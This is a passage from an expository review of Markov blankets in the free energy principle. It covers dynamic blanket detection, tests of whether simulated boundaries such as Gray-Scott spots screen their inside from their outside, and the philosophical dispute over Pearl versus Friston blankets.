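Beck and Ramstead's dynamic Markov blanket detection algorithm proposes boundaries from repeated measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point along a burning fuse. At each moment, it labels every element as part of the object, the blanket or the environment. An element's label can change over time, so the object can move through the elements or exchange them with its surroundings.

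The algorithm describes the object, the blanket and the environment with a few summary variables each. The measurements of an element depend only on the summary that matches its label. The next state of the object's summary depends on the object and the blanket, and the next state of the environment's summary depends on the environment and the blanket. Only the blanket's summary depends on all three. Similarly, an element's label can't switch directly between object and environment. As a flame passes a point on a fuse, the point's label changes from environment to blanket, then to object, back to blanket and back to environment.

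Neither the labels nor the summaries are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Given the current labels, estimate how the summaries changed over time.
2. Given those summaries, revise the probability of each label for every element at every moment.
3. Revise the numbers that relate the summaries to one another and to the measurements.
4. Repeat.

A solution's score is its evidence lower bound, the negative of the variational free energy. It rewards a close fit to the measurements and penalises unnecessary complexity. Beck and Ramstead rely on this penalty to choose among the many possible blankets. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each test system, with 50 rounds of training per run, and reported the solution with the highest score. The table shows the results for the systems in which they looked for a single object.

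| System | Object | Blanket | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | moving balls | balls during a collision | stationary balls |
| Newton's cradle, second most common result | moving balls on one side | stationary balls | moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | burning zone | front and rear of the zone | burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz system | point while it circles on the left | point while it crosses over | point while it circles on the right |

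Newton's cradle is the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row and a swinging ball at one end knocks away the ball at the other. An earlier method with fixed blankets found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The dynamic method groups the balls that move together, which is closer to what people see. But its two most common solutions describe the toy differently. In one, a single object jumps from side to side and has no blanket most of the time. In the other, the stationary balls are a lasting boundary between two moving groups.

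The fuse is the most impressive result because Friston had argued in 2013 that a candle flame could not have a blanket. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, measuring fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments. The object label followed the flame and disappeared when the flame went out. In some runs, the algorithm labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but these solutions scored lower. The object's summary variable tracked the release of heat, while the environment's variable better indicated the flame's position.

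The Lorenz system, whose equations also drive the electrochemical states in Friston's soup, has a single moving point. The point circles one centre for a while and then unpredictably switches to another. The algorithm labelled one kind of motion as the object and the other as the environment, so the blanket separates two phases of behaviour rather than two regions of space.

In the last test, Beck and Ramstead used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which loose particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects, and it used five. One was the initial disordered state, two were the membrane before and after it grew rotating projections, and two were the nucleus before and after it tightened. The algorithm therefore counted the same part of the cell as a new object when its behaviour changed. Eight particles between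 the nucleus and the membrane also kept moving from one object to another.

### Whether the labels give a size

If we know where the elements are, we can turn the algorithm's labels into a size. If 12 neighbouring points on the fuse have the object label, the flame is about 12 spacings long. We could track that length over time and compare it between flames, which a fixed blanket does not allow. The length measures the enclosed region, not how far the flame can spread heat or set other things alight. This method also fails where the object is a phase of motion, as in the Lorenz system.

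Anyone who wants such a measurement must still decide:

- which quantities to measure, where and how often
- how many objects to allow for
- how many summary variables to give each object, blanket and environment
- how many "roles" each label may have, meaning different patterns of behaviour under the same label

The roles matter for the fuse, because burned and unburned fuse behave differently but both belong to the environment. Beck and Ramstead allowed 12 roles in total, and the algorithm typically used about seven. For the simulated cell, they gave each object and each blanket only one role, to favor compact objects. Favoring compactness makes sense when looking for a nucleus, but it might split up an agent whose parts are spread out.

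Beck and Ramstead warn that the current version is not reliable for prediction. It assumes that the summaries change linearly and treats any departure as noise. It also lets the labels change independently of what the blanket is doing, so without new measurements it soon fails to track which elements belong to the object. The algorithm considers only solutions with no direct links between the inside and the outside. It can therefore find the best description that includes a blanket, but a separate test is needed to check whether that blanket screens off the inside in the original data.

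### From simulations to organisms and AI agents

A later paper, Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), describes a program that looks specifically for agents, using unlabelled data from a simulation of several simple ones. The program groups variables that share information, tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. It merged agents that interacted, shared resources or did exactly the same thing. For example, separate solar panels that respond identically to the sun form a single agent, so two panels on opposite sides of a city would make an agent as wide as the city. Zarncke says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data.

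*Design, Cups, and Blankets*, the clearest extension of Beck and Ramstead's algorithm in 2026, adds a designer's requirements to the score, so that the algorithm looks for a boundary that both fits the data and does a particular job. The simulated cups have 30 points from top to bottom. With the same data from a double-walled cup, the blanket most often had three points under the requirements for an espresso cup and 21 under those for a travel mug. Another simulation gradually raised the desired outside temperature of a teacup. The blanket had two points for every target up to 76 degrees and 11 at 80 degrees. The paper presents these results as an illustration of the theory, not as empirical validation. They show that the blanket of an unchanged object can become seven times as large because the user wants something different.

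Other work from 2026 comes closer to organisms and robots but does not use dynamic detection to find their boundaries:

- López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest looking for overlapping blankets around the processes that keep an organism going, and allowing these blankets to change over time. The proposal is conceptual.
- *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* locates boundaries around simulated chemical spots that grow and divide, using the flow of material, and finds that they fail to screen off the inside.
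- *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent's blanket as its observations and actions, so there is nothing to detect.
- Thomas, Hashash and Saad (2026), in *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents*, propose using blankets to decide which robots, drones and vehicles on a wireless network need to coordinate. They expect active inference to adjust the blankets without a separate detection algorithm.

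AI agents' blankets are easier to detect than animals' in one respect, because developers can record what happens inside the agents. But Zarncke notes that an agent based on a large language model may run on several computers and depend on human operators, and that overlooking a common cause can put the boundary in the wrong place. An investigator would have to decide whether to record the operators as well as the computers before the algorithm could label any of them.

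## Testing whether a boundary separates inside from outside

A boundary that Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds still has to be tested to see whether it screens off the inside from the outside. Several groups have worked out when boundaries in systems of a few variables pass this test, and in October 2026 John E. Pearson ran such a test on a simulated medium full of spots that grow and divide. Most of the boundaries that Pearson and these groups examined fail the test.

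### Missing contact and independence

The early literature on the free energy principle used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions: the pattern of missing direct influences among the four kinds of states, and screening off at steady state. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither condition implies the other.

Their proof uses a system with one variable of each kind:

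- rate of change of external = −external − ⅔ sensory − ⅔ active + noise
- rate of change of sensory = −⅔ external − sensory − ⅔ active + noise
- rate of change of active = −⅔ sensory − active − ⅔ internal + noise
- rate of change of internal = −⅔ sensory − ⅔ active − internal + noise

The equations contain no direct link between the external and internal variables, but at steady state the two correlate at 0.44. Fixing both blanket variables lowers this only to 0.15 because, as in the one-way example above, the blanket's present state doesn't fully record its past. If we vary the push from sensory to external and the matching push from active to internal, and hold the others constant, the remaining dependence vanishes only at a few exact strengths.

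Biehl and colleagues also built a system that fails in the opposite way. Its internal and external variables directly influence each other, with a strength of about −0.08, but the effects cancel and leave the two independent given the blanket. A researcher who finds this independence in data therefore can't conclude that the inside and outside don't directly influence each other.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) reply in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that the point is "generally true", but that the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions. They derive a kind of flow that ensures this, which must have no circulating part that links internal and active states with external and sensory ones. They illustrate the two conditions with a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury is sensory, its volume is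 active, and the height of the column is internal. Once we know the volume, also knowing the air temperature doesn't help us predict the height. But in a narrow glass tube the volume practically fixes the height, so very little variation in the height is left to screen off.

This reply defends the principle by limiting it to systems with the right kind of flow. Friston's 2013 paper presented blankets as almost inevitable wherever forces have a short range, but under the narrower principle researchers have to find out which real boundaries have that flow. Biehl and colleagues add that a stricter version of the flow condition turns the four kinds of states into a chain, in which sensory states no longer act directly on internal ones. They doubt that "sensory" is then the right word. Friston and colleagues regard the chain as a legitimate special case and compare it to a cell whose membrane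 shields the filaments beneath it, which in turn shield the interior.

### Why driven systems leak

Screening is easiest to guarantee at thermal equilibrium, where every process runs backwards as often as forwards. The probability of a state then depends only on its energy. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* explains that if the inside and the outside do not interact, the energy is a sum of two parts, one for the inside with the blanket and one for the blanket with the outside. Probabilities are exponentials of energy, so the sum becomes a product:

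p(internal, external | blanket) ∝ exp(−E(internal, blanket)) × exp(−E(blanket, external)),

with energy in units of temperature. This is the blanket condition. Unfortunately, an organism at equilibrium is dead. Living things spend energy to keep some processes running in one direction, and the simple link between contact and probability then breaks down.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, calculated how badly it breaks down in the simplest driven systems, which are linear and weakly coupled. They expanded the precision matrix in powers of the coupling strength. To first order, the entry that joins inside and outside is zero, as the theory requires. To second order, with one variable of each kind and noise of unit strength, it is

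−¼ × [(sensory → external) × (sensory → internal) + (active → external) × (active → internal)],

where each arrow stands for the strength of a push. A leak therefore appears as soon as one blanket variable pushes both sides, unless the two products happen to cancel.

A small leak doesn't show that a real boundary is close enough to a blanket, because weak coupling shrinks both the leak and the overall correlation between inside and outside. In the one-way example, reducing each push from 1 to 0.1 lowers that correlation from 1/3 to about 0.005. Fixing the blanket then lowers it to 0.0025, so the blanket removes only half of a correlation that was already close to zero.

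Aguilera and colleagues found no leak at second order in a ring where influence travels one way, from external to sensory to internal to active states and back, or in a system whose boundary is two layers thick. Both leak when coupling is stronger. Perfectly symmetric influences give an exact blanket at any strength, but they consider this symmetry unrealistic for organisms, which depend on unequal exchange with their surroundings to stay different from them. They conclude that the required structure exists only in "a very narrow space of parameters". They also found that a linear system can have a function from the average internal state to the average external state without having a blanket, so finding such a function is not evidence that a boundary screens the inside from the outside.

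Linear equations leave out most of what makes organisms complicated, and *Knitting a Markov blanket* reports tests on two nonlinear systems with six variables each. One was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, for which Friston's group had earlier found a blanket in a Gaussian approximation. The new analysis estimated the true distribution from ten million simulated runs and found that inside and outside still shared information given the blanket's state. Two uncoupled Lorenz systems, used as a control, shared almost none.

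The other system had six switches, each flipping with a probability that depended on the switches connected to it. When connections were equal in both directions, the conditional mutual information was exactly zero. When they were unequal, it tended to rise with entropy production, which measures how easily one could tell a recording of the system from the same recording played backwards. This counts against the theory, because organisms produce a lot of entropy. However, the result comes from 10,000 random settings of a very small system, and defenders of blankets have long argued that the size of the system matters.

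### Large systems and approximate blankets

Conor Heins, a co-author of the six-variable tests, had already examined the argument from size in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022). The paper derives the exact condition under which missing contact produces independence when the steady state is Gaussian. For a given external and internal variable, the condition uses a sum over all the other variables. Each term is the strength of the circulating flow that links one of these variables to the external variable, multiplied by its precision entry with the internal one. Inside and outside are independent only if this sum is zero.

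If forces are local, most of these numbers are zero. Suppose that each of the two lists has five nonzero entries at random positions. The chance that the lists don't overlap is about 19% with 20 variables and 97.5% with 1,000, so most pairs in a large system should pass. But a strict blanket needs every pair to pass, and among 1,000 pairs with a 97.5% chance each, about 25 would fail. The positions aren't random either. Variables just inside and just outside a membrane are near the same parts of it, so overlap is most likely there. Heins and Da Costa agree with Aguilera and colleagues that missing contact alone doesn't guarantee a blanket, and they leave to future work whether realistic systems are local in the required sense.

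Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, accepts that some pairs of internal and external variables will fail the test. A "blanket index" adds up Heins and Da Costa's totals over all such pairs. The index is zero for a strict blanket and small for a weak one. Sakthivadivel argues that weak blankets are almost universal in large systems with processes at many speeds, because fast exchanges average out over the longer times on which a system keeps its characteristic properties. For example, a cell constantly swaps water molecules with its surroundings, but its volume may hardly change. Only the variables "we wish to measure" need screening. Exceptions to the near-universality of weak blankets include parts that mix strongly with one another and things that are decaying into their environment.

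Approximate separation is a more believable picture of an organism than perfect separation, but it is hard to use as a test because Sakthivadivel gives no value at which an index stops being small. The index is also a plain sum, so a positive leak in one place can cancel a negative one elsewhere. And a result about nearly all systems of some class doesn't show whether a particular membrane belongs to the majority. To find out, someone has to choose an object with a visible boundary and measure what crosses it.

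### Spots that grow and divide

In 1993, Pearson showed that a simple model of two reacting chemicals produces spots that reproduce. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* returns to that model to test whether the spots have blankets. One chemical, the substrate, enters the medium everywhere. The other, the activator, turns substrate into more activator and gradually decays. If u and v are their concentrations, the equations are

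∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v.

The terms with ∇² describe diffusion, uv² is the rate of the reaction, F sets the supply of substrate, and F + k is the rate at which activator disappears. With F = 0.018 and k = 0.055, spots of activator grow, stretch and split in two. They compete for substrate, and some die.

Nothing in the equations marks where a spot ends, so Pearson used a fixed procedure on each image:

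1. Mark every pixel with more activator than a cut-off calculated from the image.
2. Treat peaks at least 24 pixels apart as the centres of spots.
3. Divide the marked area between the centres, along the low ground that separates them.
4. Merge touching pieces if circles of the same area would overlap, since step 3 sometimes cuts one spot in two.

Each image is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. Pearson summarised the inside of a spot by the average amount of activator in its core, and the outside by the average in a ring 24 pixels wide around the spot. The proposed blanket was the flux, the net diffusion of each chemical across the spot's outline. One long simulation supplied 500 images and 96,315 observations, each of one spot at one moment.

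Friston's account asks three things of such a boundary, and Pearson tested all of them.

| Condition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary changes slowly | A spot moves about 3% of its radius in the time that activator takes to decay in empty medium. The flux changes more slowly than the inside, but not more slowly than the outside. | Partly met |
| Exchange has a direction | Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in every observation. | Met, but almost by definition |
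| The boundary screens off the inside | Inside and outside share more information once the flux is known. | Failed |

Pearson gives little weight to the correct result on the direction of diffusion. The procedure defines a spot as a place with a lot of activator, and the reaction there uses up substrate, so diffusion could hardly have gone the other way.

### Why knowing the flux makes matters worse

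The inside and outside of a spot share 0.075 nats of information before any conditioning. Conditioning on a strict blanket would reduce this to zero. Conditioning on the flux increases the shared information by 73%, to 0.130 nats. Conditioning on the concentrations of the two chemicals at the boundary instead reduces it by only 19%, to 0.061 nats.

The rise is the same collider effect as in the household alarm example. Diffusion across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides, so both influence the flux. Suppose the flux were the inner concentration minus the outer one. Learning that the inner concentration is 5 might reveal little about the outer one by itself, but if we already know that the flux is 3, we can infer that the outer concentration is 2. The flux in the simulation depends on more than two averages, so the relation is looser, but it works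 the same way. The concentration at the boundary, by contrast, can partly screen the inside from the outside because it is a state of the medium through which influence passes.

Biologists could easily run into this problem when studying a cell's boundary. Exchange across the surface is an obvious thing to measure, and membrane voltage is also a difference between two sides. Including either measurement could make an otherwise good boundary look leaky.

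A linear correlation test would have hidden the effect. The correlation between inside and outside was −0.240, and conditioning on a single combination of the two fluxes weakened it to −0.190, which looks like 38% screening when measured as shared variance. A further 2,500 runs gave nearly the same figures. The information estimate also detects nonlinear relations, and it uses both fluxes together. When Pearson sorted spots into 20 groups with similar flux, inside and outside shared more information within 17 of the groups than in the whole population.

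Crowding, size and stage of life did not explain the dependence, although it was about four times as strong in older spots as in the youngest third. When Pearson instead used a fixed cut-off to find spots, conditioning on the flux again raised the shared information, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats, but the linear correlation shrank to about a third of its former size once touching spots were included. The existence of the leak is therefore much better established than its size. Pearson kept the flux as the main candidate throughout, because picking whichever variable turned out best would have been the "Markov blanket trick" of fitting a partition after the fact.

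Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for each spot. It rose towards division and dropped afterwards, as one might hope for in a living thing. A crude measure of how far a spot's profile differs from the average one followed the same pattern, and the two curves correlated at 0.934. The spots' outlines don't screen the inside from the outside even though their free energy follows this pattern, so finding the pattern is no substitute for a test of screening.

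### How thick a boundary has to be

A thin outline does not separate the inside from the outside, but a thicker one might. Pearson added a band of the surrounding medium to the blanket, described it by a few averages of both chemicals, and measured how much information the inside still shared with the ring just beyond the band. As a control, he repeated this for discs of the same size in places without a spot.

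| Width of band (pixels) | Around empty patches (nats) | Around spots (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| no band, only the flux | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

True values cannot be negative, so those below zero are noise in the estimate. The top figure for spots differs from the earlier 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside slightly differently here. When the band is 24 pixels thick, a little more than the radius of a spot, it screens off the inside from the outside almost completely. So these spots have a boundary of the kind the theory needs, if we accept one that thick.

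Including the band in a spot's extent is awkward because a spot with a radius of 21 pixels then covers about 4.6 times its original area. Where two spots are less than 24 pixels apart, each one's band also includes part of the other, so the enlarged bodies overlap.

Most of the blanket's width also has little to do with the spot, since 16 pixels are enough even around an empty patch. Judging from the equations, this is probably because local changes fade quickly in medium without spots. A change in the substrate fades to 37% of its strength over about 14 pixels, and a change in the activator over about five. Once we have recorded a band wider than 14 pixels, little of what happens on one side is still detectable on the other. The medium determined how far an agent's influence travelled in the row of cells discussed earlier, and here it also determines most of the blanket's width. Two identical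 organisms in different surroundings could therefore need blankets of very different widths, and comparing those widths would tell us mainly about the surroundings.

Only the remaining eight pixels seem to be due to the spot, and that figure is rough. Pearson tested no widths between 8 and 16 or between 16 and 24, so the true difference could be from almost nothing to nearly 16 pixels. The control also used one sample of 8,000 patches, while the spots had three samples. Even a precise figure would measure how far the spot's presence lengthens correlations in the medium, not what the spot can control.

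Pearson lists several limits on the test. It uses summaries of the inside and the outside rather than every pixel. This doesn't undermine the finding of a leak, provided that the outlines themselves don't distort the comparison, because the full states must share at least as much information as their averages do. Summarising the boundary is riskier because averaging can stop it from being a blanket, as in the earlier example. A complete record of concentrations along the outline might screen better than two averages do.

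The test also uses only the boundary's state at a single instant, and the boundary's history might screen off the inside from the outside even where its present state does not. The equations contain no noise, although Friston's theory assumes random fluctuations, and Pearson could not prove that one long chaotic run samples the steady state the theory refers to. The results also cover only one setting of one chemical model. They refute the idea that anything compact and persistent with short-range interactions has a blanket at its visible edge, but they don't show that a bacterium lacks one, because a bacterium has a membrane that restricts diffusion and a spot does not.

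### Measuring degrees of separation

If real boundaries leak, measuring how much they leak makes more sense than asking whether they are Markov blankets. Several measures are available, and they are suited to different questions.

| Measure | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information | what inside and outside still share once the boundary is known | a low value may mean that they never shared much |
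| Share screened | the fraction of the original information that the boundary removes | it is negative if the boundary is a collider |
| Blanket index | the circulating links that prevent independence | leaks of opposite sign cancel |
| Infiltration and exfiltration | information that bypasses the boundary at each step | a lifetime's values need combining |
| Screening thickness | how much of the medium a blanket must include | it depends heavily on the medium |
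| Markov blanket density | the strength of screening at each place | it doesn't say which places form one boundary |

The first two measures, leftover information and screened share, can rank the same boundaries in opposite orders. In the weak version of the one-way example, only about 0.000003 nats remain after conditioning, far less than the 0.061 nats left by the boundary concentration of a chemical spot, but that is still a quarter of the original information. An ideal blanket around two strongly related systems might leave 0.001 nats out of 1, which is over 300 times as much leftover information but a screened share of 99.9%. The leftover amount is the more relevant measure for predicting the inside from the boundary alone, while the share is more relevant to whether the boundary is what separates inside from outside.

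Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns every point in space a Markov blanket density between 0 and 1, which measures how close inside and outside are to being independent, given a local blanket around that point. The density depends on the observer and the scale of observation. The result is a map of how insulation varies from place to place, rather than a line around an agent. Such a map could be useful for a colony or a swarm, where any sharp outline would be arbitrary. Possati also proposes that agents tend to move towards places where insulation is weaker and they can interact more. So far, the support for this approach consists of theorems and simulations, not measurements of organisms.

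A density of 1 means only that all the information the inside holds about the outside comes through the blanket. Possati also claims that it cuts inside and outside off from each other, making inference impossible, but this confuses screening with isolation. In the Gaussian example with three variables, the blanket screens off the inside perfectly, and the inside still holds about 29% of the information about the outside that is available at the interface.

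To get an agent's size from such a map, we would have to draw a contour at some chosen density, and the size would depend on our choice. We would also need a reason to think the contour surrounds an agent, and Pearson's figures suggest that it might not. With a band 8 pixels wide as the local blanket, 0.092 nats remained around the spots and only 0.018 around the empty patches, so the best-insulated places on the map would probably be the empty ones.

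## The argument that blankets belong to models

Possati's density depends on the observer, and Pearson had to choose summaries of a spot's inside and outside before testing its outline. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues argue that nobody can find a blanket without making choices like these. They conclude that a blanket belongs to someone's model until a further argument connects it to the world. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

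1. A Markov blanket is a pattern of conditional independence among the variables of a model.
2. The pattern depends on the variables, the level of detail and the data that the modeller chooses.
3. A pattern in a model marks a boundary in the world only if we have a good reason to match the two.
4. The mathematics of blankets does not supply that reason.
5. Therefore, finding a blanket does not by itself show where an agent ends.

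If this argument is right, organisms could still have real boundaries, and blankets could even represent them. It implies only that calculation alone cannot settle the matter. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from supporters and critics of the free energy principle, and some of the supporters accept more of the argument than one might expect.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

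Bruineberg and colleagues call a blanket a Pearl blanket when someone uses it for inference within a statistical model. The alarm and the tinnitus form the Pearl blanket of John's phone call, which means only that an owner who knows the state of both can ignore the rest of the network when predicting the call. They call it a Friston blanket when someone takes it to be, or to represent, a real boundary of a physical system, such as a cell membrane. In their view, Pearl blankets are well established but settle few philosophical questions. Friston blankets could settle many more, but they depend on strong assumptions.

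Theorists often move from one use to the other without defending the step. Bruineberg and colleagues take an example from two consecutive pages of *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, by Micah Allen and Friston (2018). On the first page, a blanket can describe the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. On the next, a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". An organism that loses its boundary falls apart, but if the blanket is only a description of that boundary, losing the blanket just means that a scientist needs a new description.

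Other works state that a blanket "induces" conditional independence. But a blanket is defined by conditional independence, so it cannot also cause it, any more than a low monthly average can make the days cold. A membrane might cause the independence by stopping molecules from crossing, and the blanket would then describe the result.

Bruineberg and colleagues compare a Pearl blanket to a contour line on a map. Rivers and mountains on the map stand for things in the landscape, but nobody expects to find contour lines on a hillside. Kiefer and Hohwy (2022), in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, reply that contour lines also represent something real, the elevation of the land. A hiker who sees many lines close together is right to expect a steep climb. On their view, a scientific model represents the world by sharing its structure, so a pattern of independence can in principle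 be attributed to a real organism. This is a good answer to the objection that mathematics could never describe a boundary, but it doesn't show that any particular blanket describes one. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that this depends on how well the description fits the evidence.

The two kinds of blanket go with two research programmes. In "inference with a model", the organism uses a model of its surroundings, and the scientist tries to find out which one. For example, researchers have combined recordings of the brain's magnetic fields with eye tracking to work out what model a person's brain might use to direct their gaze. This work involves two models, the researchers' computer program and the model they attribute to the brain. Pearl blankets can simplify the calculations in either model without implying anything about where the person ends.

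In "inference within a model", the scientist starts with a network that represents both the organism and its surroundings, and uses a blanket to determine which part is the organism. The organism is now a region of the network instead of something that uses a network. This programme requires Friston blankets, and a measure of an agent's extent relies on it.

### Ramstead's reply

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one construct in two mathematical settings. Pearl applied it to fixed networks and Friston to systems that change over time. Ramstead compares this to the number 1, which is the same object whether we treat it as a natural or a real number, although its properties differ. No natural number lies between 1 and 2, but infinitely many real numbers do. Friston (2022), in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, agrees that the construct is the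 same in both settings.

Ramstead is right about the formula, which requires the same conditional independence in both settings. But the analogy also shows why results from one setting may fail in the other. The rule that every number has a next one holds for the natural numbers but not the real numbers. Similarly, Pearl's rule for finding a blanket from missing arrows works in networks without loops, but Biehl and colleagues' four-variable system shows that it can fail when the parts influence one another in loops. The success of blankets in machine learning is therefore no evidence that they work for organisms.

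Bruineberg and colleagues also identify assumptions that only the dynamic setting needs, for example that the system has a steady state and that this state usefully describes an agent in its environment. Each assumption could be false of a real animal, though none of them makes the dynamic blanket a different mathematical object.

The distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets also holds if both use the same formula, because it concerns what people use the formula to claim. A bank can describe the growth of savings with the same equation a biologist uses for bacteria, and we would still want separate evidence about the bacteria.

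Ramstead's other reply is that the free energy principle is physics, not metaphysics, and is compatible with treating every scientific model as a useful fiction. On this view, he sees no deep difference between inference with a model and inference within one, since the scientist is modelling in both cases. Bruineberg and colleagues have little objection to this position, but they doubt that it fits what others in the field have claimed. They cite *Multiscale integration*, whose first author is Ramstead and which calls its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological", meaning that they are about what exists. If blankets are only useful fictions, it is hard to see how they could show that an agent is larger than its brain.

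Ramstead adds that scientists can compare models of boundaries by how well each accounts for the data. This is a fair point against the charge that any boundary is as good as any other. But such a comparison only ranks models of the same data, so we cannot use it to decide which data to collect.

Parr (2022), in *What's special about space?*, also rejects the idea of two kinds of blanket and looks for the difference in the models instead. Parr's example is three beads on a string with a spring between each pair of neighbours. Once we know the position of the middle bead, knowing the position of one outer bead doesn't help us predict the position of the other. The middle bead is also a boundary in the ordinary spatial sense, because the springs push the beads apart and make it very unlikely that one will pass another. A blanket between the past and the future lacks this feature. On this account,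 facts about forces and positions make a statistical boundary a spatial one too.

Parr adds that a blanket "must always be defined in relation to a model", meaning a joint probability distribution. This concedes the first step of the critique, though the concession may be small, since a physical system could have a joint distribution whether or not anyone studied it. The dispute is then about how much the modeller contributes by choosing the variables in that distribution.

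### The doctor's hammer

Even when everyone accepts the same model, its blanket may be a strange place to put an agent's boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues show this with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap with a small hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose. Their network has seven variables:

- The doctor's intention influences the hammer.
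- The patient's intention influences the motor command from the brain.
- The hammer and the motor command both influence the spinal neurons.
- The spinal neurons influence the leg's movement, as does anyone who kicks the leg from outside.

If the motor command is the internal state, its blanket consists of its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the spinal neurons), and the child's other parent (the hammer). The hammer is included for the same reason as the power surge in the alarm example. Once we know that the spinal neurons fired, learning that the doctor tapped the knee makes it less likely that the patient meant to kick. Friston's scheme counts the hammer as a sensory state of the patient because something external moves it, although a doctor's hammer is not one of the patient's sense organs.

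We can try to avoid this by choosing a different interior. Bruineberg and colleagues consider the first two in the table, and Pearl's rule gives the others.

| Internal states | Blanket |
|---|---|
| motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, leg movement, outside kick |
| patient's intention, motor command, spinal neurons | hammer, leg movement, outside kick |
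| all of these and the leg movement | hammer, outside kick |

The blanket includes the hammer in every row. In the last row, the interior contains all of the patient's variables in the network, so none of them are on the blanket. Without the hammer, the remaining blanket variables would no longer screen off the inside from the outside, so they would not meet the definition of a Markov blanket.

When the spinal neurons are the interior, the doctor's tap and the patient's command also have the same position in the graph, since both are parents. The pattern of arrows doesn't make one of them the patient's own action and the other an interference.

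Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022), in *Redressing the emperor in causal clothing*, explain that what is missing is the distinction an agent has to make between the effects of its own actions and events that would have happened anyway. Rats that have learned that a light signals food expect food when the light comes on by itself, but not when they turned it on by pressing a button. When a doctor taps a patient, the tap is an action from the doctor's point of view and an event in the world from the patient's. Btesh and colleagues conclude that where we draw the line depends on the modeller's goal, so the line cannot determine where the physical boundary is.

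### Whether a better model removes the hammer

The network is crude because it omits the steps between the hammer and the spinal neurons. The hammer hits a tendon, the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, and a sensory nerve carries a signal from the muscle to the spinal cord. If we add these steps, the other parent of the spinal neurons is the signal in the nerve, and the hammer is no longer in the motor command's blanket. This is an improvement, since the nerve belongs to the patient and is part of how the patient senses things. The original example is therefore persuasive partly because it omits these steps.

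We can add further steps, such as the chemical that the nerve releases across a tiny gap to the spinal neurons. The blanket then moves into the spinal cord, and the nerve, the muscle and the skin of the knee are all outside it. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson (2017), who points out that however close to the brain we place the last cause of what someone perceives, we can find a closer one. The direct cause of a neuron's firing depends on how finely we describe the chain of events, so the blanket does too.

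One could instead treat the whole body as the interior. Adding detail between the hammer and the body would then move the blanket to the surface of the skin, where most people would want it. But that answer would be right only because we had already decided that the body was the agent.

Adding time to the model doesn't help much either. In a time-indexed model, each variable appears once for every moment, and arrows run only from earlier moments to later ones. The tap and the command at one moment both influence the spinal neurons at the next, so the hammer is still the other parent of the command's child. Hesp (2022), in *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality*, describes a row of five variables in which the middle one changes twice as fast as its neighbours, and they change twice as fast as the two at the ends. Every other parent of the middle variable's children is then also a parent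 of the middle variable itself. We no longer have to explain why a variable with no direct influence on the interior is on the blanket, but the same variables remain on the blanket as parents.

The steady-state version of the theory avoids Pearl's graph rule, but its long-run probabilities are poorly suited to describing the knee-jerk reflex. A patient spends almost none of her life having this reflex tested if her doctor taps her knee three times every few years.

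### How the description changes the blanket

The hammer example depends on one small network, but Bruineberg and colleagues' more general premise is that conditional independence always depends on how we describe a system. The three-variable Gaussian example makes this precise. The internal and external variables correlate at 1/3, and fixing the blanket variable lowers this to zero. Now suppose that we can only measure the blanket variable with an instrument that adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the reading is 2 instead of 1, while its covariance with each of the other variables is still 1/2. Once we know the reading, the covariance between inside and outside is

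1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 2 = 1/8.

Each of them has a remaining variance of 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8, so the correlation is

(1/8) ÷ (5/8) = 0.2.

The system hasn't changed, but the variable we recorded is not a blanket. If the noise has variance v, the remaining correlation is v ÷ (2 + 3v). This is about 0.04 when v is 0.1, and it approaches the original 1/3 as the noise grows and the reading becomes uninformative.

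This kind of dependence should not worry a realist much. If we take 100 readings at the same moment, each with independent noise, their average has a noise variance of 0.01, and the remaining correlation falls to about 0.005. Better measurements bring us closer to a blanket that was already there. Anyone who tests a membrane with a noisy instrument should be careful, though, because even a perfect blanket would appear to leak.

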